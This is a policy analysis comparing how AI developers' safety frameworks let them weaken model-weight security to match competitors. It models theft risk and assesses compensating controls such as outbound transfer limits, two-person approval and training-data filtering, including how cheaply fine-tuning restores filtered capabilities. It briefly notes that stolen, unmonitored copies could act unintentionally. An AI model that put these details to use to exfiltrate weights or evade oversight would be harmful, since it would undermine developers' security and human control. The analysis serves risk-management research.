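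Some of these measures may also make theft harder, because an isolated network offers fewer ways to move the weights out. But OpenAI listed only malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as dangers that Astra's safeguards had to cover. It did not list theft of the weights. Neither post states a Critical standard for weight security, so an outsider cannot tell from the posts whether Astra's weights meet one.

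### Anthropic's clause and the end of its pause pledge

Anthropic's framework made allowance for a competitor's conduct before OpenAI's did, though at first only in very narrow circumstances. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, traces how that allowance changed. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

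In October 2024, Anthropic replaced an earlier clause with a much broader one, which it kept in version 2.2 in May 2025. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would also press for US regulation to bring the total risk down to an acceptable level.

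The 2023 policy would have relaxed restrictions because the world might need a powerful model for its defence. The later clause required only that Anthropic's restraint would achieve little.

Anthropic's required safeguards included a standard for weight security, so the later clause covered shortfalls in that security, while OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether they are covered. The later clause was also easier to use, because Anthropic could act on a forecast that a competitor would soon pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the competitor already has. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the other developer, but they report no such promise from Anthropic.

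Anthropic considered the increase in risk attributable to itself, while OpenAI has to consider the overall risk of severe harm. In practice the two tests may often give the same answer, since both measure how much one company's change adds to an existing danger.

Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

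Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer was less careful. Under the condition Semafor reported, a competitor that was close behind or ahead could be a reason not to pause, even if it was very careful.

The condition fits Google's collective-action argument. That argument is weakest when one developer is well ahead, which is presumably when Anthropic might still pause. But under such a rule, if several companies are close together and all have weak security, none of them would have to stop.

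### Meta's security standard

Meta, by contrast, puts most of the flexibility in the standard itself. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, assigns each model a risk threshold before counting any mitigations. A model is High if its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to a catastrophic outcome, such as a cyber attack with large-scale casualties. It is Critical if continued development could itself contribute in this way, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

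For a High model, Meta promises to start procedures for tighter access to the weights and for security protections against theft and tampering. On paper, it qualifies its promise only for Critical models, the more dangerous class, where it promises tighter access "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta can therefore leave out a control that costs too much and still say it has met its standard, whereas Google would at least have to judge that the remaining security was adequate.

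Meta may intend something stricter. It says the security a Critical model needs, including very limited access to the weights, is incompatible with active development, which requires a larger team to work with the model. Meta will continue development only after it completes its risk assessments and validates safeguards that reduce the risk to its lowest threshold, "moderate or lower". This reads like a commitment to stop, which is hard to reconcile with a standard that requires security only as far as it is commercially practicable. That limit may apply only to how tightly Meta secures the weights during the stop.

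Meta's release conditions are firmer than its security standard. Meta will deploy a High or Critical model only if validated mitigations bring its risk down to moderate or lower. Weak security could block a release only if Meta counts theft when it assesses that risk. The lowest threshold covers a model's contribution to harm "across plausible deployment and development scenarios", which could include a stolen copy without safeguards. If Meta considered theft implausible, it could approve a model based on refusals and classifiers alone.

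Meta also compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies', to anticipate risks and choose tests and mitigations. Its release conditions include no provision for lowering security to match that of similar models.

Competitors' models could still affect how Meta classifies its own. If another company has already released an equivalent model, Meta's may no longer "uniquely enable" anything, and it might be High rather than Critical. Williams and colleagues describe unique enablement as central to the thresholds in Meta's first framework. The second version relies on it less, since a substantial contribution is enough to make a model High. Several of the cyber scenarios also compare costs with what would be feasible without any frontier AI, which keeps competitors' models out of that baseline.

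Benefits matter less in Meta's release conditions than in Google's. Meta records a model's anticipated benefits when it plans development, and it says final decisions may consider factors outside the framework. But for High and Critical models, the release conditions cover only risk. Meta therefore could not justify openly releasing such a model by its benefits alone, and would first have to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

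Meta is also more open about security. It commits to publishing a report for each frontier model it releases, whether closed or open, with an overview of how it protects the weights. Meta may redact the report, so a particular gap might not appear in it, but Google promises less than this about a model for which it has accepted weaker security.

### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA

Microsoft and Amazon consider other available tools at an earlier stage, when they assess how dangerous a model is. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft looks at what a model adds to existing tools and information, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives a material advantage over public research or existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

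Either passage could have an effect similar to an exception for weak security, although neither is one. Suppose a company's new model can help with a cyber attack, but a free model already helps just as much. The company might conclude that its model adds too little to need stronger protection. The stricter standard would then never apply, so the model's security would not fall below it. This decision may also be harder to notice than an exception, because the company has not missed any stated requirement.

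xAI and NVIDIA were among the thirteen organisations, including Shanghai AI Lab, that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues identified at least six that compared risk with competitors' models, and neither company was among them. This does not mean that either would hold back a poorly secured model, because a framework can be flexible without mentioning competitors.

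### The provisions compared

The table leaves out version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, as well as Microsoft and Amazon, whose comparisons affect whether a threshold applies. The row on halting development describes a restriction, and the table includes it because it is OpenAI's clearest rule on missing security.

| Provision | Trigger | Conditions | Disclosure | Covers weight security? | Development or release? |
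|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Security is below the recommended level | Google judges it adequate, or finds that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks | No duty to announce the exception | Yes | Both |
| OpenAI, marginal risk | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards stay above the other developer's | Public acknowledgement, with information to validate the comparison | Unclear; probably not | Mainly release at High; both at Critical |
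| OpenAI, halt at Critical | A model reaches Critical | Development stops until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls | No separate duty to announce the halt | Yes | Development |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small | Anthropic would argue for US regulation | Yes | Whichever the lowered safeguard applied to |
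| Meta, Critical threshold | Tighter access to the weights is not feasible or commercially practicable | Release only at moderate risk or lower; development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable | Overview of weight security in the report on each release | Yes | Both |

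## Matching the security of comparable models

Google's collective-action argument supports letting a developer match its competitors' security, because a thief can always steal from the least careful company instead. The argument is strongest if someone has already published an equivalent model, because extra security then no longer keeps a dangerous capability away from anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to published models, which it says add minimal risk if they merely replicate capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

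A developer that relies on this argument has to judge that the other model is as capable as its own and no better secured, and that matching that level of security adds no meaningful risk. Williams and colleagues divide the assessment in much the same way, and note that the companies' frameworks don't explain how to carry out any of these steps.

### Choosing a baseline

The argument is about marginal risk, which is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. But the result depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several that a developer could use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's previous model, or a competitor's model.

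Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. If a competitor's model that helps with biological weapons has already leaked, the risk from the theft of a second such model counts in full under a pre-AI baseline but hardly at all under a post-AI one.

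Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. Anthropic used both in its policy at the time, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic measured a model's danger before mitigations against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could consider a competitor's conduct when deciding which safeguards to require.

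Google's comparison with similar models uses a post-AI baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether such a baseline should include a company's own earlier models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects including them for open releases and calls it a slippery slope to justify each release by comparison with the company's last one. The same objection applies to security, because a company that secured its previous model poorly could use that poor security as the standard for its next model.

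### Whether the other model is as capable

Companies find it hard to measure the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection, and it applied that protection anyway. Assessing a competitor's model is harder, because a company may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it will lower its own security for no good reason.

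The two models also have to be comparable in the area that makes them dangerous. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Kimi scored 47 on a general index of capabilities, against 65 for the leading public model. Neither result shows how much Kimi would help with a cyber attack.

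British and American government institutes tested an earlier model in the series, Kimi K3, on offensive cyber tasks. One of their benchmarks used 41 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far a model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 did better than other open-weight models but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer that had relied on general benchmarks could have wrongly concluded that Kimi K3 was as capable as the leading US models.

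Closed models are also difficult to compare. The danger of a stolen model depends on what it can do after the thief removes its safeguards, but a company can usually test a competitor's closed model only with the safeguards in place, so it may see a refusal where a thief would get an answer. It can test an open-weight model much more thoroughly because it can remove the safeguards itself.

### Whether the other model is less secure

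A company's security is harder to judge from outside than its models' refusals. A competitor can test refusals by buying access to a model and asking it dangerous questions, but nobody can test how well the company protects its weights without attacking its systems, which would be illegal without permission. A company with no known thefts may have excellent security, or it may have been lucky or failed to notice a theft.

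Developers publish little that would help others compare the security of their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by the Stanford University research centre CRFM, gives companies a point for disclosing specific steps to prevent theft of their weights. According to CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned the point in the 2025 edition by citing its general framework for AI security. Its answer listed access controls, filters against malicious prompts and checks on training data. The filters and data checks do little to stop someone from copying the weights. The answer did not include how many people could access the weights or which attackers the controls should stop.

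The index also gives a hypothetical example of a good answer, in which a company encrypts its stored weights, keeps the keys in hardware and audits staff access every month. Even that answer would not let a competitor compare its own security with the company's, because the competitor still would not know whether an employee acting alone could copy the weights or whether the audits had ever caught anyone.

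Other sources give only partial information. Safety frameworks describe the security a company intends to have. OpenAI has promised summaries of outside audits and Meta has promised overviews of its weight security, but public documents like these will probably leave out anything that would help an attacker. A competitor might learn more from shared suppliers or former employees, although confidentiality agreements limit what they can disclose. News of a break-in shows that a company was vulnerable at the time, but the company has probably fixed that weakness since.

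Even with full disclosure, it might be unclear which company is more secure. One company might have strong defences against hackers and weak controls on its staff, while another has the reverse. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not offset weakness against another, so neither company matches the other. A developer would have to compare them on each kind of attack separately.

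Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own protections and underestimate their competitors', particularly under commercial pressure. A company that wants to release a model soon has an incentive to believe that its competitors are careless about security.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards as strict as those of the current ecosystem and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to allow comparison. A private exchange seems more realistic for weight security, since publishing the details would help thieves. But then outsiders could not check the comparison, and two companies that shared their weaknesses might simply reassure each other.

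Open-weight models are the exception, because their weights are public and there is no security to judge. This may be why the European Union's code of practice appears to allow comparison with open models in particular. The developer still has to show that the open model is as capable as its own.

### How much risk a fourth model adds

A new developer's security can affect the overall risk of theft even when comparable models are already vulnerable. In a hypothetical case, three companies have equally capable models, and thieves have an independent 10% chance of stealing each company's weights over some period. The chance that they steal at least one model is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If a fourth company trains an equivalent model, that chance rises to 34.4% if its weights also have a 10% chance of being stolen, but only to 27.8% if better security reduces its chance to 1%.

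The stronger security therefore lowers the risk by 6.6 percentage points. If only the fourth company had such a model, the risk would fall by 9 points, from 10% to 1%. Weak security at the other companies reduces the benefit by about a quarter.

More generally, if *p* and *q* are again the chances of escape under the recommended and the existing security, and *R* is the chance that at least one peer's model escapes anyway, then better security lowers the chance of at least one escape by (*q* − *p*)(1 − *R*), as long as the thefts are independent. The benefit is halved when *R* reaches 50%, which would take seven peers at 10% each. The mediocre security of a few peers is therefore a rather weak reason to copy them.

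The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each figure below is the chance that at least one equivalent model escapes its developer's control.

| Assumption | Three peers only | Fourth at 10% | Fourth at 1% | Points saved by stronger security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent thefts | 27.1% | 34.4% | 27.8% | 6.6 |
| An equivalent open-weight model exists | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All four companies share one weakness, the only route to theft | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
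| The three peers share a weakness that the fourth does not have | 10% | 19% | 10.9% | 8.1 |
| One attacker makes one attempt, on the easiest target | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

When an equivalent open model exists, the argument for matching succeeds completely, at least while the open model really is equivalent.

Correlation between thefts can strengthen or weaken the argument. If all four companies use the same vulnerable software, one attack may succeed against all of them. The fourth company's weakness then exposes its model only when the other models are stolen too, so fixing it makes no difference on this measure. But if only the three peers use that software and the fourth company has separate weaknesses, the peers are likely to lose their models together or not at all. That leaves a 90% chance that none of their models has been stolen, so the fourth company's security matters more than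 it would if the thefts were independent.

If attackers always choose the easiest target, one company can't reduce the total risk by improving its security while others stay weak. It can increase the risk by falling below its peers. If the fourth company were at 20%, attackers would target it and the total risk would double. Several companies can also each be right that improving alone wouldn't help, but wrong to conclude that they shouldn't improve together. If two companies are at 10% and two are at 1%, neither weak company can reduce the risk alone, because the attacker would target the other one. If both improved to 1%, the risk would fall from 10% to 1%.

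Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine could claim that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies might face similar liability, especially if a company had recognised a danger and then weakened its protections because a competitor had done so.

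All these figures are based on the assumption that only the first theft does harm, which favours matching. That is reasonable if thieves publish what they steal. If they keep it, each theft gives a model to a different group, so later thefts also do harm. The relevant measure is then the expected number of thefts, which is 0.40 if the fourth company has a 10% chance of theft and 0.31 if it has a 1% chance. Stronger security at the fourth company provides this reduction of 0.09 however weak its peers' security is.

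None of this establishes how large an increase would be "meaningful", OpenAI's word. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. By that standard, an increase of a few percentage points would be large if the stolen model could contribute to mass deaths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. It also marked down version 3.0 of Google's framework for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment decisions.

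### How long an advantage in security lasts

Open-weight models usually match the capabilities of the best closed models after some months. Until then, strong security can keep those capabilities from becoming widely available. Several groups have estimated how long this lag lasts.

| Source | What it measured | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 on a stricter test |
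| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months; 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | Cyber index, best open-weight model (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, two recent open-weight models | 93 and 177 days |

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. A stricter test required the open model to have the higher estimated score. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests instead. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about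 as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

Later figures for other models fall in a similar range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies a cyber version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more for public ones. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Tom's Hardware reported that tighter US controls on chips and on training new models from the outputs of existing ones could lengthen the lag for Chinese developers to about nine months.

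Epoch AI also cannot count closed models that companies have not released. This matters particularly for theft, because a thief can steal a model before its release, when there may be no open model close to it in capability. Security therefore protects a model's capabilities for the time between training and release, plus the lag between closed and open models.

A lag of about six months reduces the value of security for any one model. If the chance of theft were 10% a year, it would be about 5% over six months, and a theft after that would add little. But those months may matter most. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A theft soon after training would take away most of that time.

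Stronger security controls also protect later models. A company that takes eight months to build them may finish too late for its current model, but they will be in place for the next one from the start. Anyone who weighs their whole cost against one model's six-month lead will undervalue them.

The lag is uncertain for dangers other than cyber attacks. AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. For example, a developer whose model accelerates AI research could not assume that an open model would do the same within six months.

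### From misuse safeguards to theft

Williams and colleagues analyse mitigations in general, but most of their examples concern safeguards against misuse. They name several conditions under which lowering one company's safeguards to a competitor's level would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged: bad actors know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. The researchers find the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

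Someone planning an attack might not know which chatbot would help most, and might use the best-known one. A thief probably knows which models are most capable but not which company protects its weights worst. Even competitors struggle to find that out, so some thieves will target the most famous company, or one where they know an employee. The case for matching among closed models is strongest if attackers choose the easiest target, but that assumption looks unrealistic for many of them.

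A user whose request is refused can try another model within minutes, but a thief cannot switch targets so easily. The operations that RAND assigns to its middle class of attackers can take ten people several months. A dishonest employee can usually steal only from his own employer, so a company that relaxes its controls on staff gives its insiders an opportunity that weak security at other companies would not have given them. The condition that attackers can easily switch to another model therefore fails more clearly for theft than for misuse.

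A thief has little reason to steal a model's weights when an equivalent open-weight model exists. Williams and colleagues point out that ordinary users may find open models hard to run. But a thief would also need to find the computing power to run stolen weights, and an open model at least comes with its architecture and instructions.

**Complementarities.** *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives evidence that two models can be more dangerous together than separately. The researchers gave models 300 tasks that required working code with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model, Claude 3 Opus, never succeeded because it refused. A weaker open model, Llama 2 70B, rarely refused but succeeded at most about 3% of the time. When the researchers asked the strong model for secure code, without mentioning the flaw, and had the weak model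 insert the flaw, the combination succeeded 43% of the time.

Other pairs gained less, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with the same strong model. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge the results, took their tasks from a model-written dataset, and tested only models that are now old. The experiment is good evidence that combining models can matter, but it doesn't show how much it matters today.

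The mechanism applies only partly to theft. It depends on a capable model refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can remove a stolen model's refusals. Combining two equally capable stolen models would therefore help an attacker only if they were good at different things. However, an attacker could also use a stolen model as the weaker model in a combination with a more capable one that its developer still controls. Jones and colleagues found that better weak models generally made such combinations more successful, so stealing a model somewhat behind the frontier could still be useful.

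Williams and colleagues also consider accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, which become more common as more people use poorly protected models. This concern mostly doesn't apply to theft, which does not change what the developer's ordinary users see. Their concern about loss of control does apply to some extent, because every stolen copy that someone runs without the developer's monitoring is another chance for a model to act in ways nobody intended.

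### Races to the bottom and gradual increases

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparison with competitors could erode standards even if every company's assessments were perfect. In a "race to the bottom", one company lowers its safeguards and others follow to keep up, which lets the least responsible company set the standard. In a "boiling frog" process, each company accepts a small increase in risk, and nobody notices how much the total has grown.

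A race over weight security would probably look different from one over misuse safeguards. Users notice within days when a chatbot starts answering questions it used to refuse, but competitors may never notice that a company has loosened its access controls, so they can't respond quickly. Companies are also unlikely to dismantle security they have already built. The greater danger is that each company postpones the next improvement because it suspects the others have done the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a similar possibility, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Secrecy would make this worse, because a company could not see evidence that its suspicion was wrong.

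The problem of gradual increases in risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", applies here almost unchanged. The invented example shows how it arises. If each company has an independent 10% chance of theft, the first adds 10 percentage points to the chance of at least one theft, the second adds 9, the third 8.1 and the fourth 7.3. Suppose that regulators allowed any company to proceed if it added less than 5 points. This test becomes easier to pass as the existing risk grows, so the first seven companies would fail and the eighth would pass with the same security, even though the chance of at least one theft would by then be 57%.

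A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* gives a more extreme example, in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of disaster. The third adds only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk, bringing it to 99.2%. The post compares AI companies to a poorly secured laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, and objects to the idea that the laboratory should be responsible only for the danger it adds beyond that posed by others. Williams and colleagues note that biologists do sometimes reason this way about a virus that several laboratories already hold, but under strict regulation that AI companies do not face.

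*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies moving baselines as the reason such increases may go undetected. Alaga and Chen want each company to state which baseline it uses, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Preparing to reduce the total is the hardest of these requests because no single company controls it. They do not ask developers to abandon post-AI baselines.

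### The cost of a fixed standard

A fixed standard would prevent gradual increases, but the Frontier Model Forum points out its disadvantages. A company that follows one could fall behind, a risk Google also raises, and may be unable to keep to it for long without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard set in 2023 could become outdated. And the extra security may protect no one if thieves steal from competitors that ignore the standard instead.

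This reply is strongest when an equivalent open model already exists. Among closed models, it depends on thieves reliably finding the easiest target, or on a weakness that exposes every company at once. In the independent example, the lone company with strong security still reduces the risk by 6.6 points, which might justify considerable sacrifice if the harm would be catastrophic.

Security is probably also less of a competitive disadvantage than refusals. A company's weights are among its most valuable assets, so it would pay for much of their protection even if theft endangered nobody. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. The remaining disadvantage comes from controls that slow research without a matching commercial benefit, such as tight limits on who can work with the weights. RAND considers these controls critical against insiders.

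A developer could compare its security with that of the best-protected similar model, rather than any similar model. Standards would still follow what is practical, but one careless company could not lower them. European transport regulation uses a similar principle, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

### Whether staying "more protective" is enough

If OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer covers weight security, it rules out a cycle in which developers keep lowering their security to match each other. The Frontier Model Forum attributes a similar promise to Anthropic's earlier policy, but the clause that Williams and colleagues quote from version 2.2 does not include one.

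OpenAI's condition would still let every company's security fall nearly to the level of the least careful one. Suppose one company has a 20% chance of theft and three others have 1% each. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 22.4%. If the three careful companies relaxed their security until each had a 19% chance, they would all still be more protective than the fourth, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 57.5%. Matching the fourth company exactly would raise it to 59.0%, so the condition would reduce the risk very little.

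The main constraint would be OpenAI's separate condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The first company to relax from 1% to 19% would raise the total by 14 points, which OpenAI would struggle to call insignificant. Smaller steps would be easier to defend. OpenAI does not give a date from which to measure the increase, so a series of small adjustments could each meet the condition if each were measured against a baseline that included the earlier ones.

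The condition works better if attackers choose the easiest target and know which one it is. They would then go to the careless company, and OpenAI could safely have only slightly better security. But if that company improved its security, the attackers would move on to the companies that had relaxed theirs because its security used to be weak.

For open-weight models, the condition means very little, since any protection at all is more than none.

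## Measures that can compensate for weaker security

Whatever its competitors do, a developer can argue that other protections make up for weaker security. Weaker security adds (*q* − *p*)*H* to the expected harm, where *q* is the chance that the weights escape under the existing security, *p* is the chance under the recommended security, and *H* is the harm if they escape. A compensating measure must therefore lower *q* or *H*, which means it must work against someone who is trying to steal the weights or someone who already has them.

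A compensating measure also has to address the weakness left by the missing control. For example, a better firewall does not replace a control that would have stopped a dishonest employee.

| Measure | Whom it hinders | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and sites | Intruders and insiders | Expert judgement |
| Limits on outbound data | Anyone copying the weights over a network | Arithmetic on file size; a developer's own account |
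| Approval by two people | A lone insider, or an intruder with one employee's account | Use by other security-conscious organisations |
| Insider-risk teams and continuous threat hunting | Insiders, and intruders who need time inside the network | Expert judgement |
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Thieves who lack the removed material or the skill to retrain the model | Experiments on small models |
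| Patched software and public-health defences | Anyone who uses a stolen model for an attack | Mostly reasoning, with little data |
| Refusals, classifiers, account bans and user verification | The developer's own customers | Company tests against customers; no effect on a thief |

### Making theft harder or easier to detect

Each copy of a model's weights gives attackers another target. RAND notes that a developer can centralise the copies on secured servers. This is easiest before release, because serving a model to millions of people requires running many copies at once.

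Limiting the rate at which data can leave a network makes model weights slow to steal, because the files are so large. Anthropic introduced such limits when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as one of more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy out one terabyte of weights in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, the transfer would take more than eleven days, which would give security staff time to notice the traffic and block it. The limit can work even after an intruder has broken through the other defences. It offers less protection to a small model and none against someone who physically removes the storage.

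Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet low enough. Its announcement gives no figure for the limits and no result from a test in which someone tried to get past them, and a developer would need both to rely on such limits.

Anthropic also required two people to authorise access to the weights. This hinders an employee acting alone or an intruder who has taken over one employee's account. It does not stop two people working together, and it is weak if the second person approves every request out of habit. Anthropic described it as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations, which is a good reason to adopt it but doesn't show how much it reduces theft.

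Both controls resemble what Google says level 3 may add to level 2+. Adding them to a model at 2+ for which Google recommends level 3 would close part of the gap, which is better than compensating for it. But Google already gives insider-risk teams and round-the-clock threat hunting as examples of 2+, so it could not fairly count them again as compensation at that level. They would add some protection to a model at plain SL2, which does not cover insiders.

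Detecting an intruder helps little unless the transfer is slow enough for staff to respond before it finishes. In the example above, a team that takes two days to notice an intruder would stop the eleven-day transfer but not the three-hour one. Threat hunting and outbound limits are therefore much more effective together than separately.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering is meant to lower *H* by removing documents on a dangerous topic before training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls this one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But someone who holds the weights can still teach the model that capability, so the value of filtering depends on how much data, skill and money that takes.

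Researchers have mostly studied how to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by testing open-weight ones, where an attacker has the weights, as a thief would. They use harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) after removing documents that contained several terms associated with biological threats. The stricter of their filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but no better than chance on the harder version of a test of threat-related biology.

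Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as the stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also added one training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biological models. Each group then tried to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

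| Study | Largest model | What the researchers removed | Resistance to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to biological threats | Substantial resistance up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Restoring it took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Full recovery for $47 to $79 of computing |
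| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone; 2.09 million with active suppression |

Unlearning, which Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, means training a finished model to lose a piece of knowledge. It usually fails within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so filtering is clearly the stronger safeguard, but how much stronger is less certain. Glarou and Jaggi also tested token filtering and found that reversing it took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning. However, their models were smaller, and they applied unlearning to a model they had already filtered.

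Training on any of these amounts of data costs little. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* as the amount needed to restore the lost performance, and estimate that one such run would cost about $50. Even with the twentyfold improvement from active suppression, a thief needs only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used in the model's original training. Suppression had a more lasting effect on medical questions, on which the model continued to perform worse than one with document filtering alone until the end of the attack.

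Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. A thief who stole the filtered model would not need 7,000 times the computing power to give it that ability, because he could fine-tune it directly on medical text.

Training data may cost an attacker more than the training itself. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The datasets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous data might be harder to assemble. That is far beyond the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 attackers but within the $1 million budget of an OC3 group. For viral proteins, the obstacle mostly disappears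 because the sequences are public.

A thief might not need to retrain the model if they can supply the missing information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models used it well. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. Filtering therefore protects best where the dangerous information is hard to find, and it hinders a thief much less if they already have the right documents.

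Nobody has shown how these results carry over to frontier models, which are much larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from fewer examples. It also notes that developers often don't report how much data they removed. An outsider would find it hard to check a claim that filtering makes up for weak security.

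### Where filtering can help

Filtering training data suits some of Google's thresholds much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Much weapons-related biology is precise knowledge of this kind. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as unresolved whether filtering can separate them. For models that accelerate AI research, filtering seems nearly useless because the developer wants the same ability that makes theft dangerous. Google also recommends the most security for these models.

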